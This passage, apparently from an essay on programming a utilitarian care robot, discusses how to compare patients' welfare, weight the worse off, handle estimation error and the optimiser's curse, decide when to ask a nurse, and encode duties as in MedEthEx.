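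Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare. These utilities come from rankings of risky prospects, so they can reflect attitudes to risk, as can the standard gamble score of the woman with hip pain. Suppose each resident's utility is the square root of her welfare. Raising her welfare from 0 to 1 then adds as much utility as raising it from 1 to 4. A robot that maximised the sum of these utilities would favour people who are badly off rather than maximise total welfare.

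Harsanyi replied that someone who judges every policy by these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is only disguising her utilitarianism. Greaves defends him on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what would make one improvement in welfare twice as large as another, so Harsanyi had no exact quantity to confuse with his own. She therefore thinks the dispute is about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the objection more literally. They begin with a separate utilitarian ranking of options without risk, and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions will rank outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum.

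Even if the dispute is only about words, a programmer has to take a side. One who sides with Harsanyi should give the hip pain the standard gamble's score of 0.8, not the time trade-off's 0.7.

### A range of exchange rates

Many choices don't depend on the exact value of w. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two cases, full comparability and none, whereas people often make judgements that need something in between. His best-known example, which Pivato retells, is Nero. We can doubt that Nero's enjoyment of the fire outweighed all the other Romans' losses without knowing the exact rate between his welfare and theirs.

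In Sen's model, the designer specifies a range of weights for each person. One action is better than another only if it has the higher total for every combination of weights within the ranges. To check whether calling the nurse is better, the designer only needs to test the combination that gives the lowest weight to everyone who gains from the call and the highest weight to everyone who loses from it.

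Suppose the weight on each person's welfare could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. If the robot calls, Ms A is 2.4 points better off, Mr B is 1.5 worse off and the nurse is 0.8 worse off. In the worst case for calling, Ms A's gain counts as 1.2 and the others' losses count as 4.6. In the best case, her gain counts as 4.8 and their losses as 1.15. Neither action is better under every possible set of weights, so the model doesn't rank them.

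Now suppose Ms A is choking, and on a longer scale she is 32 points better off if the robot calls. Even in the worst case, her advantage counts as 16 against 4.6, so the robot should call. Pivato lists public decisions that need only rough comparisons like this, such as whether to pay for emergency medical care or quarantine a few people to stop a deadly plague.

The unranked cases can matter because the totals are close only when w is near 1. If the true value of w is 2 and the other two weights are 1, calling scores 1.9 and staying scores −0.6, so a robot that stays causes a loss of 2.5 points.

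### Conventions a programmer could adopt

To calculate a single total, a robot has to use some convention for w. Each convention treats something as equal between people, and so favours some of them over others.

| Convention | What counts the same for everyone | Who tends to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal QALYs | A year in full health | People who can gain many years or a lot of health |
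| Same range | The gap between a person's best and worst options | People with little at stake |
| Money | One pound | People with plenty of pounds |
| Public weights | Whatever a public body decides | Groups the body has chosen to favour |

If every QALY counts equally, saving a 30-year-old usually counts for more than saving an 80-year-old, because the younger person has more years left to live. Two people who give the same answers on the questionnaire also get the same score, even if one minds the pain far more.

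Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give a thorough mathematical defence of the same-range convention in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them, and derive this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The results can be strange if a programmer sets the ends of the scale by the options at hand. On the ward, calling scores 1 for Ms A and 0 for Mr B and the nurse, and staying scores the reverse, so staying wins by 2 to 1. With only two options, the rule is a majority vote, and the nurse's brief annoyance counts as much as Ms A's pain.

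Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change the result. Suppose the robot counts only Ms A and Mr B, so calling and staying tie at 1 each. Now suppose it could also sound the ward alarm, which would help Ms A as much as calling but terrify Mr B, at −1.6. Extending his scale to include the alarm raises his score for being left alone from 0 to 0.42. Calling then wins with a total of 1.42, against 1 each for staying and the alarm. Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence. They quote an argument that if comparisons rest on people's preferences, evidence about how strongly someone prefers one option to another has to come from other alternatives.

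A programmer could avoid the problem by setting the ends of each person's scale at the best and worst lives that person can imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Daniel Hausman with an objection to this version. One man might be fully satisfied with cheap food, and another only with caviar. If full satisfaction counts the same for both, the robot treats the first man with his cheap food as no worse off than the second with his caviar, which is not obviously fair to the man with modest tastes.

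Amounts of money are easy to compare, but what people will pay for help depends on their wealth as well as on how much the help improves their welfare. A rich resident might pay £50 to have the robot find her television programme, while a resident on a small pension offers £10 for help getting to the toilet. A designer could give the poorer woman's pounds more weight, but would then have to decide how much more a pound means to her, which is the kind of comparison that using money was supposed to avoid.

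In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring welfare in units of the smallest difference a person can notice. A woman who can tell twenty levels of pain apart would then count twice as much as a man who can tell only ten over the same range of injuries. This favours sensitive people, which is right only if they feel more, rather than just describing what they feel in finer detail.

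A public body's weights don't settle what w really is either, but the public can see and argue about them. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, consider how decision-making machines should value outcomes, and conclude that any choice of values is "inherently contested and political". On that view, a hospital committee or health ministry is better placed to set w than a robotics company. The committee or ministry can still get the weights wrong, and may give too much weight to groups with good lobbyists.

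### Sacrificing one person for many

With the right exchange rate, the robot could calculate how much welfare each action produces in total, but it would still ignore how that welfare is distributed. Card and Smith point out that a sum treats outcomes with the same total as equally good, even if one is far more unequal. For example, welfare levels of 5 and 5 for two residents would count the same as 10 and 0.

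John Rawls thought adding one person's welfare to another's was a basic flaw in utilitarianism. In Küçükuncular's account, Rawls complained that utilitarians treat society as a single super-person. A woman can sensibly accept a painful injection today to avoid a worse illness next month, because she gets the benefit herself. But if the robot hurts Mr B to help Ms A, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain. The usual illustration is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which would be right if only the six lives counted.

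Utilitarians reply that people who feared a hospital might harvest their organs would stay away from it, and many more than five could die as a result. Küçükuncular uses this reasoning to justify a firm rule against the practice. The reply is stronger for robots than for a lone surgeon acting in secret. Thousands of robots may run the same program, so a choice that one of them makes is a policy for all of them, and somebody will find out. But the robot will reach the right answer only if someone has entered the future patients and their fear in its table, because it would operate if the table listed only the six people directly involved.

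An essay on the website Reducing Suffering defends a preference-satisfying machine on the grounds that it won't take organs if nobody wants it to. That condition may not hold, because the five patients who will otherwise die may very much want it to take them.

Critics such as T. M. Scanlon also object to the utilitarian reason for forbidding the killing. Scanlon would forbid it because nobody could justify it to the man who dies, whatever its effect on hospital attendance. The utilitarian prohibition lasts only as long as it best serves total welfare, and institutions do change their rules when circumstances change which rule does that. Küçükuncular reports that in 2020 the British Medical Association's pandemic guidance accepted taking ventilators away from patients with poorer chances to help others who would benefit more. Unlike the surgeon's victim, these patients were already gravely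 ill, but the guidance openly relied on reasoning about total benefit. Küçükuncular argues that the health service has two sets of rules, one based on need for ordinary times and one based on outcomes for severe shortages. A robot built on this model would have to know which set applied, and someone other than the robot should probably decide that.

### Extra weight for the worse off

A designer could change the formula instead of forbidding particular sacrifices. The maximin rule, associated with Rawls, ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. It would have the robot spend all night giving one very ill resident a barely noticeable benefit while thirty others went without help. Prioritarians, who are more moderate, add up everyone's welfare but give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is.

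A prioritarian robot gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. One way to do this is to add the square roots of people's welfare. Suppose the robot can raise one resident's welfare from 4 to 9 or another's from 49 to 59. If it added welfare directly, it would help the better-off resident, whose gain is 10 compared with 5 for the other. The square roots rise from 2 to 3 for the worse-off resident and from 7 to about 7.7 for the better-off one, so the prioritarian robot helps the worse-off resident.

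This rule needs better measurements than the plain sum does, because a prioritarian designer has to know where zero welfare is as well as the exchange rate. Adding 100 to all four numbers would make no difference to a utilitarian, but the robot's help would then raise the square root by about 0.24 for the worse-off resident and 0.40 for the other, so the robot would help the better-off one instead.

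NICE's severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7 are a simpler version of the idea. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect with the illness to those that people of the same age and sex would expect without it. It calculates both the number and the share of QALYs lost, and uses whichever gives the higher weight. Counting the number favours younger patients, who have more to lose, so counting the share as well helps older ones. For example, a man of 85 who can expect 0.4 QALYs instead of 4 has lost only 3.6, but that is 90 per cent of what he would have had without the illness.

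A weight of 1.7 means that one QALY for a severely ill patient counts for more than 1.5 QALYs for someone else, so the health service accepts half a QALY less in total. If the robot applied a weight of 1.2 to Ms A, calling would score 0.62 and staying 0.04. The severity weight is multiplied in the same way as the exchange rate w, but w reflects how much welfare Ms A gains, while the severity weight reflects a judgment that her welfare matters more. A designer who raises w because very ill people suffer more, and then adds a severity weight for the same reason, counts her illness twice.

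NICE's weights would also be odd at the bedside, because they depend on future health and not on current suffering. A man with advanced cancer who is sleeping comfortably could have a weight of 1.7, while an otherwise healthy woman screaming with a broken wrist would have a weight of 1.

Many utilitarians think extra weights are unnecessary because most good things have diminishing returns. An hour of company may be worth 10 points to a resident who has had none all day, and a second hour only 4. With two hours to give, the robot produces 20 points by visiting two lonely residents for an hour each and 14 by staying with one, so choosing the highest unweighted total already spreads help around. Long-run effects also favor helping the weakest, since residents who see them neglected will worry about their own future. Küçükuncular thinks this is why rules such as equal access can serve total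 welfare.

Adding up welfare gains works when the people who are worst off gain the most from help, but often they don't. A resident with severe dementia may gain 3 units of welfare from an hour that would give her neighbour 10, so a robot that maximises the plain sum will help the neighbour every evening. Prioritarians would give the resident's gain more weight. A strict utilitarian would say that the neighbour does benefit more, and that if this seems heartless, it may be because people suspect the 3 is too low. That suspicion is often reasonable, because observers are bad at rating the welfare of people with dementia.

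### Disability and the value of a rescue

This problem is most serious for disabled people. Suppose Ms F, who uses a wheelchair, and Mr G, who doesn't, both stop breathing, and the robot can help only one of them. Each would live another ten years if saved. Using the public's rating of 0.5 for a year in a wheelchair from the earlier example, saving Ms F gains 5 QALYs and saving Mr G gains 10. The robot would help Mr G even if his chance of survival was only 50 per cent and hers was 90 per cent, because the expected gain would be 5 QALYs for him (0.5 × 10) and 4.5 for her (0.9 × 5).

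Critics call this double jeopardy because Ms F already has a disability, and it also weakens her claim to rescue. Küçükuncular contrasts two views of a similar choice, in which two patients need the same liver. Ronald Dworkin might object that choosing the patient with the better expected outcome denies the other equal respect. A utilitarian would call the choice hard and insist that counting everyone's welfare equally is a form of equal respect.

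Part of the unfairness may come from a bad estimate. If Ms F rates her own life at 0.8, saving her is worth an expected 7.2 QALYs in the example, and the robot goes to her. Better ratings weaken the objection but don't answer it, because the robot would still choose the other person, by 10 QALYs to 8, if the two had equal chances.

Defenders of the QALY also point out that the same low rating would give Ms F high priority for a treatment that let her walk again. They argue that it is inconsistent to use one number when she needs treatment and another when she needs rescue. Critics answer that treatment and rescue raise different questions. She may agree that walking would improve her life and still deny that her life is less worth saving, since it is the only one she has.

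Some health economists have tried to respect both points by counting every extra year of life equally, whoever lives it, while also giving credit for better health during the years a person would have lived anyway. By this measure, saving Ms F is worth an expected 9 years and saving Mr G 5, so the robot goes to her. But the measure doesn't account for health during the extra years. It gives the same score to a drug that adds ten years in constant pain and one that adds ten years in comfort, though almost any patient would say the second is better.

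## Choosing when the estimates are incomplete or wrong

A care robot has to act even though some of its scores are guesses, its list may leave people out, and nobody knows exactly how Ms A's points compare with Mr B's. It can still estimate how far off its totals might be and allow for that when it chooses.

### How errors reach the choice

On the ward, the robot compares two totals, each with an entry for Ms A, Mr B and the nurse. Suppose each of the six entries is typically off by 0.5, in either direction and independently of the others. That is a fairly small error, since changing Ms A's relief from "very" to "somewhat" pleasurable changes its entry by 0.8. Independent errors partly cancel, so the difference between the totals is typically off by much less than 6 × 0.5 = 3. To find the typical error, you square the six errors, add the squares and take the square root, which gives √(6 ×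 0.25), or about 1.22. In general, if the error in each score has a standard deviation of s and there are n people:

standard deviation of the error in the difference = s√(2n)

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of a wrong choice depends on how large the true margin is relative to 1.22. If calling the nurse is really better by 0.1, the robot will still choose to stay 47 per cent of the time, so it does little better than choosing at random. With a true margin of 1 it chooses wrongly about 21 per cent of the time, and with a margin of 2 about 5 per cent.

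But a wrong choice at a margin of 0.1 loses only 0.1 points. Multiplying each margin by the chance of a mistake at that margin gives an average loss of about 0.05 at a margin of 0.1, 0.21 at a margin of 1, and 0.10 at a margin of 2. The average loss is therefore greatest at the middle margin, where mistakes are still common and each one is large enough to matter.

### Do more people make it worse?

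A robot that counts more people makes more mistakes if the extra people have nothing at stake, because estimating their welfare only adds error. Suppose three people each gain 0.2 from the better action, for a true margin of 0.6. The robot chooses wrongly 31 per cent of the time. If it also estimates scores for 22 people whom the choice doesn't affect, the errors in those scores raise the figure to 43 per cent. A designer can avoid this by giving people who are clearly unaffected the same score under both actions.

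If each extra person also gains 0.2 from the better action, a longer list makes the robot more likely to choose correctly. The true margin grows in proportion to the number of people, while the typical error grows only with the square root of that number. With 25 people, the margin is 5 and the typical error is about 3.5, so the robot chooses wrongly 8 per cent of the time.

Shared bias can reverse this result. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to bring the evening painkillers early, which would leave each patient 0.2 better off. If it underrates pain, as clinicians usually do, it may underestimate each patient's gain by 0.3 and conclude that bringing them early would leave each patient 0.1 worse off. The table shows how often the robot makes the wrong choice.

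| Bias against the better action, per person | 3 people | 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 76% |

A bias of 0.1 is smaller than the true difference of 0.2, so adding people still improves the robot's choices, though more slowly than without bias. A bias of 0.3 exceeds the true difference, so each extra person makes the robot more likely to choose wrongly. Its margin also looks more convincing as people are added, because 25 people all seem to favour the worse action.

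A bias that shifts the welfare totals of both actions equally doesn't change which one the robot chooses, so designers need to look for biases that favour one action over another, such as underrating pain when only one action relieves it.

### The optimiser's curse

Even a robot whose estimates are right on average will tend to overestimate how much welfare its chosen action will produce. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value has been overestimated.

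The robot picks the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best action. The chosen action's true value is no higher than the best action's. The overestimate of the chosen action is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate of the best action. Since that error averages zero, the average overestimate is zero or more.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that are all equally good. With two options, the one that looks best is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error in a single estimate. The average rises to 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 30, the number of moves Winfield's robot scored, it is about 2. The effect is smaller when all the estimates share an error. For example, if the robot overrates Ms A's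 pain under every action, all the totals shift together, so none gains an advantage.

When the options differ in true value, the robot is more likely to pick the best one, but it still tends to overestimate the option it picks. The 2006 article understated this overestimation because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. In the corrected figures, someone choosing among three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart picks the best 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

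Overestimating one of ten equally good actions can't make the robot choose a worse one of the ten, but it can do harm when the robot weighs that estimate against a loss it knows accurately. Suppose ten ways of entertaining the residents are all worth nothing to them, and each affects three people whose scores have errors of 0.5. The error in each total is 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, so the highest-scoring of the ten appears to be worth about 1.54 × 0.87 = 1.3 on average. If each activity also needs a nurse's help, and interrupting her lowers total welfare by 0.8, the robot calculates a gain of 0.5 and interrupts her, which actually produces a loss of 0.8.

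Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the robot knew beforehand. Suppose similar actions have been worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If both the past values and the errors follow normal distributions, then:

corrected estimate = estimate × 1² / (1² + error²)

Suppose the robot could take a resident for her usual walk, which it estimates at 1.5 with an error of 0.5, or try a new exercise game, which it estimates at 3 with an error of 2. The corrected value of the walk is 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, and that of the game is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. A robot that doesn't correct its estimates picks the game. It will make this kind of mistake regularly, because the actions it has the least information about have the largest errors and so produce the most extreme estimates.

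Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. A care company could estimate them from its robots' past results, but only if someone recorded how the actions turned out and not just what the robots predicted.

### Judging a robot by its own estimates

A hospital could make the same overestimate when it evaluates the robot, if it simply adds up the model's estimates of the welfare the robot has produced. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this approach on programs that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated a set of refugees for whom no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which used a predictive model to judge the assignments, still estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent.

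Bastani and colleagues show that the false gains can persist even when the models are accurate, the data came from random assignment, and separate data were used to choose the assignments and to judge them. Analysts often cite these precautions to defend the method. But two models trained on different halves of the data can still share a bias, perhaps because both are too simple in the same way, and the program then chooses assignments that both models overrate. Of the 55 articles they found in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two had used a model to estimate those gains. Some of the gains may still be real. After seeing the criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams produced new estimates that don't rely on a model.

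The alternative is to compare actual outcomes. For a few weeks, the hospital could have the robot choose at random between its two best options whenever their estimated welfare totals are close. Staff would then compare how patients fared on nights when the random choice matched the option the robot ranked higher and on nights when it didn't. The experiment sacrifices little welfare as long as dangerous options are excluded. It does require a trustworthy measure of how patients fared, because ratings from nurses who underrate pain would reintroduce the bias.

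### Testing the choice against other entries

Before acting, the robot can check whether it would make the same choice if the scores took other plausible values. One way to check is one-way sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to see how the result changes. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the most common check in public health models.

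The ward example fails this test badly. Five of its six entries are nonzero, and each of those five contains an answer that can reverse the choice if it changes by one step. For example, the robot stays if Ms A's wait doesn't bother her, or if Mr B's fall is very likely instead of somewhat likely.

Changing one entry at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Jackson and colleagues vary some of their inputs together because those inputs depend on each other. A robot should do the same with the entries for Ms A's relief and her wait, since both depend on how much pain she is in. If a score or a person is missing from the list, the robot can test the whole range of possible values.

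The test takes a computer almost no time and adds no work for the staff, but it only identifies which choices are doubtful. If a robot chooses between patients 60 times in a night shift and 40 of those choices pass the test, it still has to handle the other 20. The test also can't detect a bias that puts the true value outside the range the designer thought plausible.

### Asking first

For the doubtful choices, the robot could collect more information. Health economists calculate the value of information by comparing the expected result of choosing with it to the expected result of choosing now. Information has value in this calculation only if it might change the choice.

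Take 0.1 as the robot's best guess at how much better calling is than staying, and 1.22 as the standard deviation of its belief. If it acts now, it calls, and expects to do 0.1 better than by staying. If it could first learn the true difference, it would call only when calling was better and stay otherwise. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give the standard formula for the expected result in that case. With a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ:

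expected result with a perfect answer = m × Φ(m/σ) + σ × φ(m/σ)

Here Φ(m/σ) is the probability that calling is better, and φ(m/σ) is the height of the standard bell curve at m/σ. The result is 0.1 × 0.533 + 1.22 × 0.398, or about 0.54. Subtracting the 0.1 the robot expects without the answer leaves 0.44 as the value of a perfect answer. With the same uncertainty, a perfect answer would be worth 0.14 if the expected difference were 1, and 0.03 if it were 2.

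The 0.44 is an upper limit because it is the value of learning everyone's scores exactly. Asking Ms A reveals only her own. If she answers perfectly and the other entries remain uncertain, her answer is worth about 0.23. If her answer is no more reliable than the robot's original guess, it is worth about 0.15. The robot has to cross the ward to ask her, so if leaving Mr B for that long reduces welfare by more than 0.15, the robot should choose without asking.

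On the short-staffed ward, having the robot question patients takes little of the nurse's time, but twenty one-minute questions would occupy the robot for 20 minutes, during which it couldn't help anyone else. The greater harm may be to patients it wakes at night to ask whether they are comfortable.

Jackson and colleagues point out that an answer is worth more when the decision affects more people. It is also worth more if the robot can reuse it. A robot might ask a resident at teatime whether she would rather sleep through a late check or have someone look in. If her answer improves each of the next 100 nights by 0.15 points, it is worth 15 points. Robots should therefore ask about lasting preferences during the day and save night-time questions for things that change, such as pain.

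*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) offers another way to decide when to ask, a method called KnowNo for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. KnowNo uses past cases to set a confidence threshold, and the robot keeps every option above it. If only one option is left, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks a person. In tests, KnowNo completed tasks as often as its users had specified, with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods it was compared with. The robot can still fail if it "over-asks" when it already has enough information or "over-steps" by acting when it should have asked. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives an example of each.

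This method works better for clearing up misunderstood instructions than for making moral choices, because designers need past cases with known right answers to set the threshold. The person who gave an instruction can supply the right answer by saying what she meant, but nobody has a set of past nights on the ward for which the best action is known.

### Handing over to a nurse

The robot could instead leave doubtful choices to a nurse, who may notice things the robot's table leaves out and is answerable for the result. But if a message asking whom to help interrupts her as much as a call, it counts as −0.8 on JEREMY's scale. Even a nurse who always knew the right answer would add only 0.44 on average, so the robot should make this choice itself, although its guess is little better than a coin toss. If every entry were 20 times larger, as it might be in an emergency, her answer would add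 8.8 and the robot should ask. A robot should hand over a choice when it is uncertain and the stakes are high, and act on its best guess when little is at stake.

If each of the 20 doubtful choices took three minutes of the nurse's time, handing them all to her would take an hour of her eight-hour shift. Alerting several people at once is worse. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and alerts all the staff's phones if, for example, it finds a patient on the floor. That is sensible for a fall, but if the robot sent all 20 doubtful choices the same way, six staff who each spent 20 seconds on each message would spend a total of 40 minutes reading, not counting the time needed to act.

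Some evidence suggests that helping robots can use up the staff time they were meant to save. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a hospital using 33,079 real transport requests from Freiburg, with invented priorities, deadlines and staffing. Two delivery robots needed 56.4 minutes of staff support a day per 100 beds, for jobs like loading, receiving and cleaning. The staff's idle time in stretches of ten minutes or more, which they could most easily use for something else, fell by 11.5 minutes. The share of urgent deliveries that were late or unfinished rose by 0.82 percentage points. These staff were transport workers, so the figures don't measure nursing time, and other staffing levels could give different results.

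A robot can learn when help is worth having. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploration robot on records of simulated missions in which a remote operator could guide it past obstacles. Because help from a novice is sometimes useless, the robot learned to predict how much progress it would make with and without help. It explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts than a robot that called whenever it had been stuck for a set time. A care robot could learn that the night nurse can settle questions about medicine but not about whether Mr B likes company. The care robot would be harder to train, though, because welfare is harder to measure than the area covered, which the exploration robot could use to measure its progress.

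*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* rejects a duty always to defer to humans, because human judgement is prone to prejudice and bias. This is a fair objection to deferring in every case, but it is weaker when the robot's scores come from the same nurses it would defer to. The scores then carry the nurses' biases, and the robot lacks whatever else the nurses can see.

### Minimising the worst regret

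The remaining two responses change the rule for choosing. The minimax regret rule applies when the robot has no reliable probabilities. The regret of an action in a given situation is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have. The robot finds the largest possible regret for each action, then takes the action whose largest regret is smallest.

In the example of the thump in the night, alerting the nurse is worth 45 if the resident has fallen and −7 if he hasn't, once the other resident's loss is included. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way.

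| | Regret if he has fallen | Regret if he has not | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the nurse | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The robot alerts the nurse. This protects the resident if the robot's estimate of the chance that he has fallen is badly wrong, but the rule requires an alert after every thump. If only 3 per cent of thumps are falls, then over 100 thumps the alerts gain 3 × 45 = 135 points and lose 97 × 7 = 679. On a ward with one nurse, the patients she leaves to answer each alert bear this loss.

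The rule can also make the robot switch from one action to another when a third becomes available, even if it doesn't take the third. Suppose Mrs H is restless, and the robot can't tell whether she is in pain or lonely. Fetching her painkillers is worth 10 if she is in pain and 0 if she is lonely, while sitting with her is worth 4 if she is in pain and 5 if she is lonely. The worst regret is 5 for the painkillers and 6 for sitting, so the robot fetches the painkillers. Now suppose it could also phone her son, which is worth 0 if she is in pain and 9 if she is lonely. The worst regret rises to 9 for the painkillers, stays at 6 for sitting and is 10 for phoning, so the robot sits with her.

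When there are only two actions and the possible difference between their totals ranges equally far above and below the estimate, the rule picks the action with the higher estimated total, so it would still call the nurse for Ms A. The rule is most useful for a few serious dangers, such as falls or choking, where a designer doubts the probabilities but is sure that missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

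### Accepting a good enough option

A satisficing robot, like the imagined HedonMed, takes the first action it finds that is good enough. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes this a machine's one overriding duty. One test it gives for a good enough action is that it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Bringing a resident a blanket passes when nobody else needs the robot. On the ward, neither action passes, because calling upsets Mr B and the nurse, and staying leaves Ms A in pain. Most choices between people are like this, and a designer who wants the robot to satisfice in such cases has to set a minimum total instead.

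Ben-Haim describes a version that allows for error. The robot sets a minimum result, then picks the action whose estimate could be furthest wrong without the result falling below it:

robustness = (estimate − minimum) / size of a typical error

Suppose taking a resident to the garden has an estimated value of 6 with a typical error of 4, and playing her music has an estimated value of 4 with a typical error of 1. If the minimum acceptable value is 2, the garden has a robustness of (6 − 2)/4 = 1 and the music has a robustness of (4 − 2)/1 = 2, so the robot plays music. If the minimum is 5, only the garden has an estimate that meets it, so the robot takes her out. The choice therefore depends on the minimum, which someone has to justify. If the minimum were 6, the garden would have a robustness of zero, because any overestimate would mean that its true value fell short.

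Satisficing takes none of the nurse's time and little of the robot's. But it can leave patients worse off, because the robot may settle for music on a day when the garden would have been much better for them. On a badly short-staffed ward, there may be no action that meets the minimum, and the robot then needs another rule. An act utilitarian could still approve of satisficing when searching for a better action would lose more welfare than it gained, but not when the robot already knows of a better action and ignores it.

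It doesn't cure overestimation either. If an action is really worth 0 and the robot accepts it because its estimate is more than one standard deviation above 0, the estimate is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. An action can also pass a sensible set of tests without bringing a benefit. Siwek and Świetlicka had their program give a delivery to a robot only if the staff, the lifts and the deadline allowed it, and found that deliveries which met these conditions didn't necessarily improve the service.

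### Nurses guess too

A defender of the utilitarian robot can reply that nobody on the ward has better numbers, since the nurse also guesses how much Ms A hurts and whether Mr B will fall. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* adds that any moral theory, including one based on duties, needs numbers once someone programs it. It compares this to a doctor asking for a pain score from 1 to 10. Patients find the question frustrating, but with some thought they usually give a number or a range. A range is enough for the robot to test its choice.

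This reply is correct but incomplete. Card and Smith suspect that estimating everyone's wellbeing in even one hypothetical state of the world might be infeasible, and if so, no nurse can do it either. But a nurse doesn't try to. If she follows the rule that someone must stay with an unsteady patient, she only has to judge whether Mr B is unsteady, whereas the robot needs six entries, and their errors add up. Her rule may give a worse result than a perfect sum would, but with margins as small as the ward's, the robot's estimated sum can't reliably improve on it.

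The usual counter-reply is that a nurse's mistake affects her own patients, while a robot's may affect every ward that uses the program. Suppose 100 wards face the same kind of choice, and each has a nurse with an independent 30 per cent chance of judging it wrongly. About 30 of the nurses will get it wrong. If the wards all use one program with a 30 per cent chance of being biased on this point, the choice will be wrong either on all 100 wards or on none.

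The expected number of wrong choices is 30 in both cases, so a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare has no immediate reason to prefer the nurses. But repeated mistakes matter if harm grows faster than their number, and three bad nights in a row may be much more than three times as bad as one. If one nurse underrates a patient's pain, the next may judge it correctly. The chance that three nurses in turn all misjudge her is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, while the chance that the robot misjudges her all three times is 30 per cent. Patients may also stop trusting a machine that has failed everywhere at once.

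Disagreement among nurses can reveal a mistake as well. When one nurse rates a patient's pain at 4 and another at 8, someone may go back and ask the patient. Robots running the same program would all rate it at 4, so nobody would think to check.

The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because nurses' errors aren't independent. Nurses train in similar places and tend to err in the same direction, by underrating pain. A shared error in a program is also easier to correct, since one update can reach 100 wards overnight, while changing how thousands of nurses judge pain takes years. The program's makers can also measure the error faster than any single hospital could. If 100 wards decided their close calls by coin toss, they would collect as many results in about four days as one ward would in a year.

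## Adding duties, limits and human judgement

A hospital that doubts its robot's welfare estimates could give the robot something else to follow, such as a set of duties, a fixed limit or the example of an experienced nurse. This helps only if the alternative requires fewer estimates than adding up everyone's welfare, or estimates that are easier to get right.

### Several duties

After writing JEREMY, Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given case. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, doing good and avoiding harm. He told people to use their intuition when duties conflict, which doesn't give a programmer a rule to implement.

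Their program MedEthEx learns to settle such conflicts from examples. It advises on one kind of case, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three duties are to prevent harm, improve the patient's quality of life and respect autonomy. The general scale runs from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. For preventing harm, +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough, isn't under pressure from others and isn't influenced by things like pain or irrational fear.

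This leaves 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, listed here with their scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A patient refuses a medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about it | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
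| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would add a few months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. A depressed man refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program then searched for a principle that fitted all four answers. Under the principle it found, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. The principle also fitted the other 14 cases. The right answers came from two published bioethicists and the ethicist on the team, so this success shows that the program can extend their judgements to new cases, but not that those judgements are correct.

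No weighted sum of the three duties can reproduce these answers. Let h, b and a be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. In case 1, accepting is 3 points better for autonomy and 4 points worse for each of the other duties, so accepting wins only if 3a is greater than 4(h + b). In case 3, trying again is 2 points better for harm and benefit and 2 points worse for autonomy, so it wins only if h + b is greater than a. Together these require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible for any positive weight. MedEthEx avoids the problem because it recommends accepting a fully autonomous refusal whatever the other scores are.

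### The estimates inside the duties

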